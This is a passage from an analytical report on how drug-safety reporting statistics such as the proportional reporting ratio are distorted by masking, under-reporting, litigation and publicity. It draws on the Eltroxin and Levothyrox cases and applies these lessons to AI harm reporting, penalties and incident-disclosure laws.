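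Masking therefore matters most when a few products account for a large share of the reports of a harm. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, examined almost 50,000 drug-reaction combinations in the European Union's database and a Pfizer database. Some masking was common, but severe masking affected only 0.003% of combinations, mainly those involving rarely reported reactions. Still, removing the product that masked each reaction most revealed 974 new signals in the European database, some of them genuine. Mild masking can probably hide a signal that would otherwise be just above the threshold.

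AI may be more vulnerable than medicine because a few companies have most of the users. If one chatbot accounted for most reports of self-harm, every other chatbot would look safer by comparison. Qi and colleagues found something similar when they checked 34 common drugs that had no plausible link to bone damage. All 34 looked protective against it.

Removing the dominant product from the comparison corrects this masking but raises the ratios of harmless products as well as harmful ones. In Qi and colleagues' data, the other estimates rose about 2.35-fold. A regulator that does this will therefore find more real signals but also investigate more false ones.

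### Under-reporting that cancels out

Most drug reactions go unreported. The usual defence of the PRR is that missing reports don't change it if the same fraction is missing for every product and every harm. If only half of all users report harm, the chatbot has 10 self-harm reports out of 500 instead of 20 out of 1,000, and the share is still 2%.

van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, worked out exactly when this defence holds. They divided under-reporting into four kinds:

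- Under-reporting that affects every drug and reaction equally.
- Under-reporting that affects one drug more than others, whatever the reaction.
- Under-reporting that affects one reaction more than others, whatever the drug.
- Under-reporting that affects one reaction to one drug in particular.

Only the last kind biases the result. The proof concerns the reporting odds ratio, which compares reports that name the harm with reports that don't, but the PRR behaves almost the same way when the harm is rare. For example, if people hold back half of the self-harm reports about every model, the chatbot has 10 self-harm reports out of 990 and the other models have 100 out of 19,900, which gives a PRR of 2.01.

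Underreporting of hair loss does not cancel out when drugs are compared, because it varies by drug. Doctors and patients expect hair loss from chemotherapy and seldom report it, but they do report it after terbinafine, which people often take for fungal nail infections. This makes terbinafine look worse relative to chemotherapy than it is.

Concealment is also likely to be selective. A developer that wants to avoid a halt will hold back reports of the harm that threatens its product, but it has no reason to hold back complaints about slow replies. The PRR has no protection against this selective withholding.

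Even equal under-reporting does damage, because smaller numbers are noisier. The next table shows what happens to the real signal when only some of the reports arrive, for the chatbot and for every other model:

| Share of reports that arrive | Self-harm reports about the chatbot | PRR | 95% confidence interval | Chi-squared | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.27 to 3.15 | 8.2 | Yes |
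| Half | 10 of 500 | 2.0 | 1.05 to 3.81 | 3.7 | No |
| One in ten | 2 of 100 | 2.0 | 0.47 to 8.44 | 0.2 | No |

The PRR stays the same, but the alarm no longer goes off because chi-squared falls below 4. In practice the number of reports also varies by chance, so the PRR in the bottom row could easily be 1 or 3 instead of 2.

A developer could also avoid an alarm by losing half the complaints about its chatbot at random. If other companies pass on all of theirs, the PRR is still 2.0, but chi-squared is 3.9, which is too low to raise the alarm. An understaffed complaints desk could lose that many without anyone reading the complaints or choosing which to hide.

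Comparing one period with another partly corrects for false or missing reports. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends in AI harm are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias affects both periods equally. But the comparison does not help when the bias changes, as when a campaign of false reports began last month or a developer has just made its complaints form harder to find.

### What a surge of reports is worth

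A regulator that knows about these tricks can use Bayes' rule to decide how much to believe the reports it gets. The rule combines how likely the harm seemed beforehand with how likely the reports would be if the harm were real and if it were not.

Suppose 5% of new models cause serious harm of some kind. When a model does, there is an 80% chance of a surge in reports. When it doesn't, there is a 2% chance. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are harmful and 40 of those produce a surge. Of the 950 harmless models, 19 do. A surge therefore means that the chance of harm is 40 in 59:

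(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 68%.

If campaigns became common and 20% of harmless models got a surge, there would be 190 false surges alongside the 40 real ones, and the chance of harm after a surge would fall to 17%. Campaigns would probably also make surges more common among harmful models, but even if all 50 had one, the chance would be only 21%.

A 17% chance is more than three times the original 5%, and would still justify an investigation. But an official who would halt a model at 68% may well not do so at 17%. Real victims lose most from this, because officials can no longer distinguish their reports from the others. A developer with a harmful product benefits if officials believe campaigns are common, whether or not they are.

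Suppression similarly reduces how much a regulator can learn from the absence of a surge. With honest reporting, 10 of the 50 harmful models and 931 of the 950 harmless ones produce no surge, so the absence of one lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 5% to 1.1%. If developers suppress enough reports that 45 of the 50 harmful models produce no surge, the chance falls only to 4.6%.

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. They do show that a regulator should worry about both campaigns and suppression, because when a reporting system suffers from both, the regulator has little reason to act on a surge in reports or to relax when there isn't one.

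### What it costs to clean the data

Removing duplicates is the simplest defence. If somebody had copied one invented report 11 times, merging the copies would leave 11 self-harm reports out of 1,001 and a PRR of 1.10. Honest reporters create duplicates too, for example when a patient, a doctor and a company all report the same injury. But Cutroneo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed best method for finding duplicates, and that some will probably remain after any cleaning.

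Comparing the FDA's case numbers finds only some duplicates, because one injury reported through several channels can get several numbers. To find more, Qi and colleagues looked for records of the same drug with the same treatment start date, reaction date, and patient sex and country. In one part of their study, they removed 1,215 of 12,392 records this way. They acknowledge that matching records aren't always duplicates, since two patients can match on all these details.

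That mistake would be easy to make with a chatbot. A faulty update may cause the same harm to hundreds of people using the same version in one country on the same day, and their reports look more like copies when the fault is more widespread.

Verifying each case is more accurate but much slower. Cutroneo and colleagues treat ratios like the PRR as a first filter partly because following up every signal would take too many people. They want reviewers to read the written account of what happened to the patient. The FDA's public files omit these accounts to protect privacy, so outside researchers may have to request them.

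Reviewers also have to be equally strict with every model. Suppose they reject one in five self-harm reports for lack of evidence. If they do this for all models, the PRR stays at 2.0. If they do it only for the chatbot they are investigating, it is left with 16 self-harm reports out of 996 and the PRR falls to 1.61.

Separating reports by who sent them can quickly expose a distortion. For one HIV drug involved in mass litigation, Qi and colleagues found that counting only reports from health professionals cut the odds ratio from 157.9 to 6.33. Excluding reports marked as coming from lawyers is less reliable, because some reports that law firms prompt arrive through patients or manufacturers with the sender's occupation left blank.

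Chatbot users often have no doctor or nurse to report for them. If professionals sent one in ten of the reports in the example, counting only theirs would leave two self-harm reports out of 100. The alarm would not go off, as in the bottom row of the table on missing reports.

Dividing reports by usage avoids some of the PRR's problems. Suppose the chatbot's 20 self-harm reports come from 10 million sessions, a rate of two per million. Adding 500 trivial complaints or 200 reports about a rival does not change that rate. But false self-harm reports still raise it, and withheld ones still lower it. Equal under-reporting does not change the PRR, but it lowers the usage-based rate and makes every product look safer than it is.

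Usage figures are also hard to get. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the official mileage that California collects for self-driving cars. It had no such record for deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), so it estimated use from the number of "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The developer of a commercial chatbot has the best usage figures and also decides what counts as a session.

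Abraham and colleagues also adjusted the deepfake figures for publicity, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake". This should remove some of the reports prompted by publicity. But real harm also causes publicity, so the adjustment can remove part of the rise that a regulator most needs to see. The researchers concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate for judging risk, and they want expert panels to interpret the results.

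Checking complaints against the developer's logs is the best defence against invented conversations, and it takes only seconds. However, a genuine complaint may also fail to match, for example if the user borrowed a friend's account, reached the model through another company's app, or complained after the developer had deleted the log. The developer also cannot tell from a log whether anyone was hurt.

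### How a filter can hide harm

Suppose the chatbot's developer announces that it received 21 reports of self-harm and removed 11 that it found to be false. The PRR falls from 2.08 to 1.0. Another developer receives 20 reports, all genuine, and removes 10 that it says it could not match to its logs. The PRR falls from 2.0 to 1.01. Anyone who sees only the final figures will think the two products are equally safe.

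The second developer has deleted the same reports it would delete to conceal harm, but it can give a respectable reason for each deletion. One report looked like a duplicate, another lacked medical evidence, and a third came from a law firm. Staff who trust the product may believe all these reasons. If a signal is right at the threshold, removing one report is enough to bring it below.

Someone who wants a halt can misuse a filter too. If 10 of the chatbot's 1,000 reports mention self-harm, its PRR is 1.0. If a hostile reviewer throws out 600 complaints about slow replies as "spam", 10 of the remaining 400 reports mention self-harm, which raises the PRR to 2.5 and sets off the alarm.

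The choice of comparison group can also hide a signal. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that appears to damage the heart when researchers compare it with all other drugs. The signal may disappear when they compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, because many of those also damage the heart. Similarly, a developer of companion chatbots could ask a regulator to compare its product only with other companion chatbots. If 2% of the reports about those also mention self-harm, the PRR is 1.0, even though the whole group may be dangerous.

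These problems don't justify using raw data, which would still include the 11 invented reports. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full set of reports and using restricted comparisons as a check. In their tests for lawsuit reports, Qi and colleagues similarly kept every report in the main analysis, then repeated it without particular groups and showed how the results changed. A reader who disagrees with one of their exclusions can look at the figure calculated without that exclusion.

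A developer could also fix its filtering rules before any reports arrive, then publish the PRR before and after each filter, with the number of reports removed and the reason. The second developer would then have to disclose that its PRR was 2.0 before it deleted half of the self-harm reports. An outsider could read the ten deleted reports in an afternoon, but to judge whether they were genuine, the outsider would need access to the developer's logs, or someone other than the developer would have to run the filter.

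## How publicity, lawsuits and campaigns have inflated reports of harm

Researchers have looked for inflated reporting in drug safety databases, mostly the FDA's. Some compared the number of reports before and after an official warning or a burst of advertising by lawyers. Others removed the reports that lawyers had submitted and checked which signals changed. Most of the findings can be true together, even though they seem to conflict, because the studies covered different drugs and periods.

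### After an official warning

If publicity produces reports, an FDA warning about a drug should bring more of them. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, tested this on 100 drugs. They compared the number of reports in the two quarters before each warning with the number in the two quarters after it. For 43 of the drugs they could make the same comparison around a "sham alert", a date five quarters before the real warning. They also repeated the test over four quarters, and for reports of the particular reaction that the FDA had warned about:

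| Reports counted | Quarters before and after | Rises of 50% or more, real warnings | Rises of 50% or more, sham warnings | Median change, real | Median change, sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports about 43 drugs | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1% | 9% |
| All reports about 43 drugs | 4 | 12 | 12 | 5% | 30% |
| The reaction in the warning (61 drug-reaction pairs) | 2 | 10 | 14 | −3% | 0% |
| The reaction in the warning (61 drug-reaction pairs) | 4 | 17 | 33 | −4.8% | 59.3% |

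Reports rose no more after real warnings than after sham ones. In the first three rows, the difference between the medians could easily be due to chance. In the last row, the difference is significant but in the opposite direction to what stimulated reporting would produce.

The four quarters after each sham date are the four just before the real warning, which probably explains that odd result. The FDA presumably issued many of its warnings because reports of the reaction were rising, so the sham comparison included that rise. This suggests that reports often lead to warnings, but it also makes the sham dates a poor control. The warnings might have kept reports level when they would otherwise have fallen, and this comparison could not detect that.

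The study also left out the quarter in which the FDA issued each warning, so it would have missed a burst of reports that lasted a few weeks. A warning may also reduce the number of people taking the drug. If prescriptions fall by 20% while each injured patient becomes 25% more likely to report, the number of reports stays the same. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., and used a data-mining platform built for the FDA's reports, so they may have preferred to find the reports reliable.

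Hoffman and colleagues did find clear rises for a few drugs, and they list earlier studies with more dramatic results. In Italy, three out of four official warnings increased reporting. FDA researchers found a large rise in reports of muscle breakdown linked to statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, after a warning about one of them, cerivastatin. Most of these studies looked at one drug or one group of drugs, and researchers are more likely to pick a drug when something conspicuous has happened to it. A typical warning may therefore bring few extra reports, even though an occasional one brings many.

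### Lawyers' television advertisements

*Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting*, which found no significant effect, used much shorter periods. Tippett and Chen matched 412,901 reports about 28 groups of drugs with 53,765 national television airings of lawyers' advertisements between June 2015 and June 2016. They tested whether reports about a drug increased in the week after more advertising, an FDA safety action or news coverage.

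An FDA action in the previous week was associated with about 19% more reports, and news coverage with about 9% more. More Google searches for a drug were also associated with more reports about it. The FDA result is compatible with Hoffman and colleagues' finding, because a rise lasting a few weeks would show up in weekly figures but could disappear from a comparison that skips the whole quarter. But together, these factors explained only about 4% of the variation in weekly reports.

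Advertising had no detectable effect on the number of reports, even those sent by lawyers. Tippett and Chen considered whether advertisements might affect reports indirectly by prompting people to search online. For Xarelto, a blood thinner, searches fell sharply after advertising peaked. But advertising still had no significant effect when they removed searches from the calculation.

Lawyers sent 6% of the reports, and patients and other consumers sent half. For the typical drug, the lawyers' share was 0.6%. But lawyers sent 68% of the reports for testosterone, in bursts many weeks after advertising had peaked. This fits Schachtman Law's objection that a report can reach the FDA months after someone sees an advertisement. If a law firm collects clients all summer and files their reports together in the autumn, a week-by-week comparison will show no link, even if every client came through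 television. The study is therefore good evidence against an immediate surge in reports after advertising, but weak evidence against a delayed one.

Looking at one drug makes it easy to find a link between advertising and reports of harm that may not be real. Reports about the antibiotic Avelox jumped in February 2016, a couple of months after a small burst of advertising, which looks like a delayed response. But reports did not increase after a much larger burst that March.

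Drug and device companies have nevertheless cited stimulated reporting in their defence in court. One maker of hip implants wanted to present lawyers' advertising as a "perhaps more credible" explanation for a rise in complaints after a recall. In a trial over Neurontin, a Pfizer drug, an expert witness showed a graph of suicide reports with four years shaded and labelled "publicity bias". Tippett and Chen object that the graph did not show how much publicity there had been or where it came from. The judge excluded the testimony on the narrower ground that the shaded years fell outside the period relevant to the case. An AI company could draw a similar graph of complaints about its chatbot, but it would need to show the amount and source of the publicity before anyone discounted those complaints.

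### What lawyers' reports do to other signals

Lawsuits over one side effect can also distort the figures for another. Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting*, looked at three harms that doctors already knew about. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes birth defects, and the cholesterol drugs atorvastatin and rosuvastatin can cause muscle breakdown. Isotretinoin and atorvastatin had both attracted prominent lawsuits about other side effects. The researchers calculated the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for each harm every year, with and without the lawyers' reports. These were the largest changes they found:

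| Drug and known harm | Year | PRR without lawyers' reports | PRR with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin, birth defects | 2006 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Isotretinoin, birth defects | 2013 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Atorvastatin, muscle breakdown | 2015 | 18.0 | 15.4 |

Lawyers' reports strengthened the signal for isotretinoin at first and weakened it later, but hardly affected the one for rosuvastatin. All three signals met the researchers' test in every year, and Rogers and colleagues concluded that the lawyers had not meaningfully distorted them.

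That conclusion depends partly on the test, which required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval that did not extend below 1. The rule that Evans, Waller and Davis used on British data requires a PRR of at least 2. Under that stricter rule, the lawyers' reports would have removed the isotretinoin signal in 2013, when they lowered the ratio from 2.2 to 1.9. The atorvastatin signal fell by about the same proportion but stayed far above both thresholds.

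Muñoz and Dal Pan, the two FDA officials who warned about masking, were replying to this study. Brennan reports that 90% of the 209,198 signals examined appeared with or without reports connected to lawsuits. Another 6% or so appeared only with those reports. The remaining 4%, more than 8,000 signals, were hidden until those reports were removed. Many of the hidden signals concerned kidney damage, probably because lawsuits had made it a common complaint in the database.

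Both findings can be right. If lawsuits hide 4% of signals, someone who checks three at random has an 88% chance of finding none hidden. Rogers and colleagues also chose well-known harms, and atorvastatin's signal was so strong that it could weaken a great deal without disappearing. A new side effect, with a handful of reports and a ratio close to the threshold, is much easier to hide.

The damage also depends on how many of a drug's reports come from lawsuits. For metoclopramide, a stomach drug, the officials classified 65% of 27,918 reports as connected with litigation, which leaves about 9,800. If 98 of those mentioned a side effect unrelated to the lawsuits, its share would be 1% of them but only 0.35% of all the reports, and a PRR of 2 would fall to 0.7. So lawsuits can make a drug look safer in every respect except the one in dispute. Metoclopramide is an extreme case, but according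 to *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*, lawyers sent 49.2% of the reports about that drug.

Lawyers' reports might also create a signal where none existed. Pharma Manufacturing's *Celebrex Vexed* (2011) describes a conference poster by Nicholas Schluterman and Sheila Weiss Smith, who estimated that lawyers had inflated the signal linking the painkiller celecoxib to heart problems by a factor of 2.86. On that estimate, a reported PRR of 3 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.05, which is no signal. Smith was the expert from the Neurontin trial, and her work suited Pfizer, which also made celecoxib and had a lot to lose from such signals. An inflated signal can still reflect a real harm. Vioxx, which worked in much the same way as celecoxib, did cause heart attacks.

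The clearest example of inflation is tenofovir, an HIV drug whose signal for bone death shrank sharply when Qi and colleagues counted only health professionals' reports. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of its 7,027 cases and health professionals only 148. Lawyers' reports had made the signal about 25 times as strong, but the health professionals' reports alone would still have given an official reason to investigate. Counting only health professionals' reports also cut the odds ratio for efavirenz, another HIV drug, from 38.9 to 2.22. Patients often take several HIV drugs together, so a lawsuit over one may also add to the reports about the others.

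These studies measured signals, so they do not show whether the FDA ever restricted a drug because of inflated reports. Changes to a thyroid medicine in New Zealand and France are more informative because governments did act.

### New tablets in New Zealand

In 2007, about 70,000 New Zealanders took Eltroxin, the only approved brand of levothyroxine, a drug that replaces a hormone their thyroid glands no longer made enough of. That year its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, changed the inactive ingredients, and one of the tablets changed from yellow to white. The active ingredient stayed the same and came from the same factory, according to *Eltroxin Formulation Change* (2013) by Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator.

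New Zealand's reporting centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine before the first about the new tablets arrived on 8 October 2007. By 8 July 2008 it had received 294 about the new tablets. Medsafe says that 251 of these arrived after the media began covering patients' complaints in mid-June, which means that reports came in more than 50 times as fast as before the coverage. The coverage greatly increased reporting, but the rise had already begun. The other 43 reports had arrived in the eight months before the coverage, three times as many as in all the years before that.

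Reports were also more common where news coverage was heavier. Auckland, where the story received less attention, had about 31% of the population but only 16% of the reports. Three regions with heavy coverage in local newspapers had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports. A person in those regions was therefore about 3.6 times as likely to report as a person in Auckland, although everyone was taking the same tablets.

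Some of the pressure was organised. A small-town pharmacist gave interviews about patients who had fallen ill and helped many of them get other brands. Online groups passed on rumours that the tablets came from India and contained monosodium glutamate. Medsafe could disprove both, since GlaxoSmithKline made the tablets in Germany and the ingredient list was available. The pharmacist seems to have been sincere, and nothing suggests that anybody invented symptoms.

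Medsafe reacted quickly once the reporting centre told it about the rise in June 2008. It reassessed the new formula, asked other countries about their experience, consulted hormone specialists and ordered independent tests of every batch. The results came in August and showed nothing wrong with the tablets. But the surge continued, with 492 reports in September. In October the health minister approved two other brands. Reports fell to 177 that month and 21 in November. According to Medsafe (2009), the total for Eltroxin had reached 1,384 by the end of December, equivalent to about 2% of its users.

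So the reports did change a decision, but they did not lead to the product's removal. If New Zealand had followed a halting rule based on the raw number of reports, it would probably have withdrawn Eltroxin in June or July, before the laboratory had finished its tests. Patients who needed the hormone every day would have had no approved brand to take. The Ministry of Health asked its British counterpart, the MHRA, for a review in April 2009 and received it that November, after the tablets had been tested and 17 months after Medsafe had noticed the surge. According to Medsafe's *MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review* (2013), the review found that Medsafe had acted appropriately.

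### Was it a false alarm?

The laboratory tests could rule out contamination or the wrong dose, but not the possibility that some patients felt different on the new tablets. To get the formula approved, GlaxoSmithKline had submitted a study showing that it delivered a similar amount of the drug to the blood. Such studies compare averages, and Medsafe concedes that a few patients will absorb a new version differently and that small differences matter for levothyroxine. If one patient in 20 had noticed a change, that would have been 3,500 people, more than twice the number of reports.

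Critics also pointed to the approval study. A press release reproduced in Scoop's *Why didn't alarm bells ring over Eltroxin results* notes that almost 25% of the participants had a health problem while taking the new formula, compared with 8% on the standard one. Such studies are small. With 24 participants, those percentages would mean six people against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

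Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* that New Zealand patients had seldom reported side effects, and that the coverage encouraged them to report reactions the authorities would otherwise have missed. They therefore reject the usual account of a health scare. If they are right, the figures before June 2008 were too low and the later ones were closer to the truth.

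Much of the evidence fits both accounts. If publicity prompts people to report, the regions with the most coverage will send the most reports, whether or not the tablets caused the symptoms. Two other facts suggest that many patients wrongly blamed the tablets. About half of the symptoms, including itching, eye pain and indigestion, are not typical of too little thyroid hormone. Medsafe also says other countries using the same formula did not see reports on this scale. A small group probably had real trouble adjusting, and publicity probably added a larger group whose symptoms had other causes. Nobody has reliably measured the size of either group.

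Some people in the second group may have felt ill because they expected to, which researchers call the nocebo effect. Their symptoms are real and they believe the product caused them, so a reviewer who phones them will hear a consistent, honest account. Confirming that a report is genuine therefore does not show that the product was responsible.

### Newspapers and television

When New Zealand switched patients to a cheaper, generic version of an antidepressant, some complained of side effects. Newspapers covered the complaints five months before television news did. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) compared the effects of the two and found that reports of side effects rose significantly after the television stories. According to *Health Scares*, a review of such episodes, the reporting rate was more than 210%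 higher after the television coverage than after the print coverage.

Television came second, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. Some viewers may already have read about the side effects, and a second round of stories can persuade people who ignored the first. Even so, if a broadcast can triple the number of reports in a month while the drug stays the same, it will trigger a rule that stops a product when reports double.

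Publicity can also reduce the use of a product without any official decision. The same review cites a study of a British local newspaper that ran negative stories about the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella). Vaccination rates fell by almost 14% in the area the newspaper covered.

### The same medicine in France

The same thing happened in France as in New Zealand, on a far larger scale. In March 2017, the drug company Merck replaced the lactose in Levothyrox, its levothyroxine tablet, with mannitol and citric acid. The French regulator, ANSM, expected some patients to have trouble and started monitoring them that month. In August, patients began sending many reports through the health ministry's website, and ANSM (2017) widened its investigation from thyroid problems to all side effects.

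According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients in France reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, 42% of the year's total, and most of their reports concerned the new formula of Levothyrox. Staff at the drug safety centre in Nice reviewed 1,544 reports from patients, of which 1,372 concerned Levothyrox. This many reports about one drug could mask signals for others.

A surge in reports also makes the usual correction for under-reporting misleading. ANSM estimated that 1.43% of patients on the new formula reported side effects. If 94% of reactions had gone unreported, the median rate Hazell and Shakir found, nearly 24% of patients would have had side effects. ANSM thought under-reporting was much lower than usual in this case, which makes sense after months of publicity. The usual correction would therefore have exaggerated the harm many times over.

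To find out whether the tablets themselves were harmful, the regulator used health insurance records, which do not depend on anyone choosing to report harm. According to ANSM's *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine*, the researchers compared 1,037,553 people who received the new formula in spring 2017 with the same number of similar people who had received the old formula in spring 2016. They followed each group until the end of the year, for seven and a half months on average.

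The results did not support the idea that the new formula was itself toxic, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. ANSM thought they reflected the difficulty some patients had in switching, and noted patients' complaints that nobody had properly informed them. The study is much stronger evidence than the number of reports, because publicity about side effects could not add people to only one group. But insurance records can miss tiredness or low mood that never leads to a prescription or an appointment. In a separate analysis of the reports, ANSM could neither identify which patients were at risk nor suggest a cause for their symptoms.

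France made a wider range of levothyroxine products available from October 2017, two months after the mass reporting began, without waiting for the insurance study. That study followed patients until 31 December, so it could not have produced results before 2018. The old formula is still available under another name, Euthyrox. It was due to leave the market in 2025, but *Lévothyrox* (Coucke-Haddad, 2025) reports that sales will continue until the end of 2028. The reports of harm led to a change that will have lasted more than 11 years, although the best study found no evidence that the new tablets were toxic.

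Once patients distrust a medicine, a much smaller change can bring new complaints. Israel approved two more levothyroxine products in 2013, after its own dispute over Eltroxin. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes several later clusters of reports about levothyroxine products, including one after a change to the information on the outside of a packet.

### Telling publicity from harm after an update

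AI companies change their products far more often than drug companies do. A chatbot update resembles a new tablet in some ways, because users notice a difference, some feel worse, and a news story may lead both groups to blame the update. New Zealand and France reduced the pressure by offering patients an alternative before settling who was right. The developer of the invented chatbot could keep the old version available, though this would help only users who realize that the new version harms them.

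A developer can also compare the two versions without telling users which one they have, which neither country did. Suppose it gives each version to a million people at random, and after a news story about the update, weekly complaints from users of the new version rise from 20 to 100. If complaints from users of the old version rise from 20 to 98, publicity explains almost all of the increase. If they rise only to 30, the new version is probably at fault.

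Users may guess their version from its tone, just as patients could see that their yellow tablets had turned white. If they guess correctly, the publicity will again affect the comparison. The developer also has to assign the versions before the story appears, and outsiders need a record of who received which. Otherwise, a company with 100 complaints about a dangerous update could say that most came from people using the old version.

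## Whether penalties or legal protection bring more honest reports

A developer that holds the only record of who used which version of its chatbot can choose what outsiders learn about any harm from the chatbot. Governments can try to influence that choice by punishing companies that hide harm or protecting those that report it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has chosen to seek punishment for the Hugging Face attack. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

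Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding faults because they expect a report to automatically trigger punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. He told Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, that policy should above all "maximize rapid disclosure, information sharing and collaborative remediation". A halting rule comes close to the automatic shutdown he warns about, since the invented developer knows that admitting a third serious harm in the first week will stop its release.

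Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls. Customers and regulators often cannot see a defect, so a company needs a reason to disclose it and must expect consequences if it doesn't. The comparison does not show how lenient or severe the law should be.

### A discount for owning up

In 1994 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School worked out how to reward companies for reporting their own violations without weakening deterrence much. Suppose a company that hides a violation has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $50 million. Hiding it costs $5 million on average, so if the government fines companies that report themselves $4.9 million, reporting costs less. A company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose about $5 million.

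The fine for reporting should be slightly less than *pF*, where *p* is the chance of discovery and *F* is the fine for hiding a violation. The government also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that come forward. A full amnesty would be a mistake in this model, since a company could break the rule, keep the profit and report itself without paying a fine.

The result assumes that the fine is the only thing a company loses by reporting. For an AI developer the main loss may be the halt. If the halt costs *H* and the fine for reporting is *r*, the developer reports when

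r + H < p(H + F), or equivalently r < pF − (1 − p)H.

With a $100 million halt and a 10% chance of discovery, the halt uses up the first $90 million of any discount:

| Fine for hiding | Highest workable fine for reporting if there is no halt | Highest workable fine for reporting if there is a halt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | −$85 million |
| $900 million | $90 million | $0 |
| $1.9 billion | $190 million | $100 million |

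The negative figure means the government would have to pay the developer $85 million to report. Even waiving the entire $50 million fine would not be enough, and paying companies to report dangerous products would reward them for making such products.

Changing the length of the halt is more promising. Suppose a developer that reports a fault promptly faces a short pause costing $5 million, while one that hides it and gets caught faces the full $100 million halt. Hiding costs $10 million on average, so reporting is cheaper even without a fine. But this works only if the developer can fix the fault during the short pause. If it can't, the regulator has to choose between keeping its promise of a short pause and protecting users.

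### Pilots who report their own mistakes

People who favour protection often cite aviation. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) places advanced AI development in the same "security-critical" category as aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

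The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, funds the system but doesn't run it. NASA's role matters because pilots had been reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them.

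The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone unless they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation but will normally waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it is not available to pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

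The system has recently received roughly 100,000 reports a year. That volume suggests that protection works, but it doesn't measure the share of mistakes that pilots report. Some reports may also be trivial, because a pilot who fears a suspension has good reason to file a report just in case.

European aviation rules rely more on mandatory reporting. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and other staff to report listed safety problems within 72 hours, and provides a voluntary channel for other problems. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

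### Why a developer is not a pilot

A pilot can usually report a mistake without grounding the aircraft, so the threat of punishment is the main reason to keep quiet. If a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 and the FAA has a 30% chance of finding out, filing a form that prevents the suspension saves the pilot $6,000 on average. The hypothetical developer has a 10% chance of being discovered, so if California waived its maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would save $100,000 on average, while a halt would cost it $100 million.

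Pilots are also less able than AI developers to hide a mistake, because a controller or the other pilot may notice it, or radar may record it. And they risk their own lives if the same problem recurs, whereas a developer's managers may never meet anyone their chatbot has injured.

Aircraft manufacturers are a better comparison, because they can lose billions if regulators ground their planes. They get no such immunity, and US rules require them to report certain defects within 24 hours of identifying them. But duties and penalties don't always produce honest reports either. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes had crashed, killing 346 people, and US regulators had grounded the model for about 20 months.

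Aviation protects individuals who report mistakes and imposes stricter duties on companies. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a similar mix for AI, with both compulsory and voluntary reporting. For example, an engineer who misconfigured a test environment could report the mistake without losing their job, but the company would still be liable for hiding it.

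### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and some of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents the same way.

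The EU's AI Act sets two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how their providers can comply. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

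The main rules for developers of advanced models differ greatly in their deadlines and penalties:

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | $1 million per violation |
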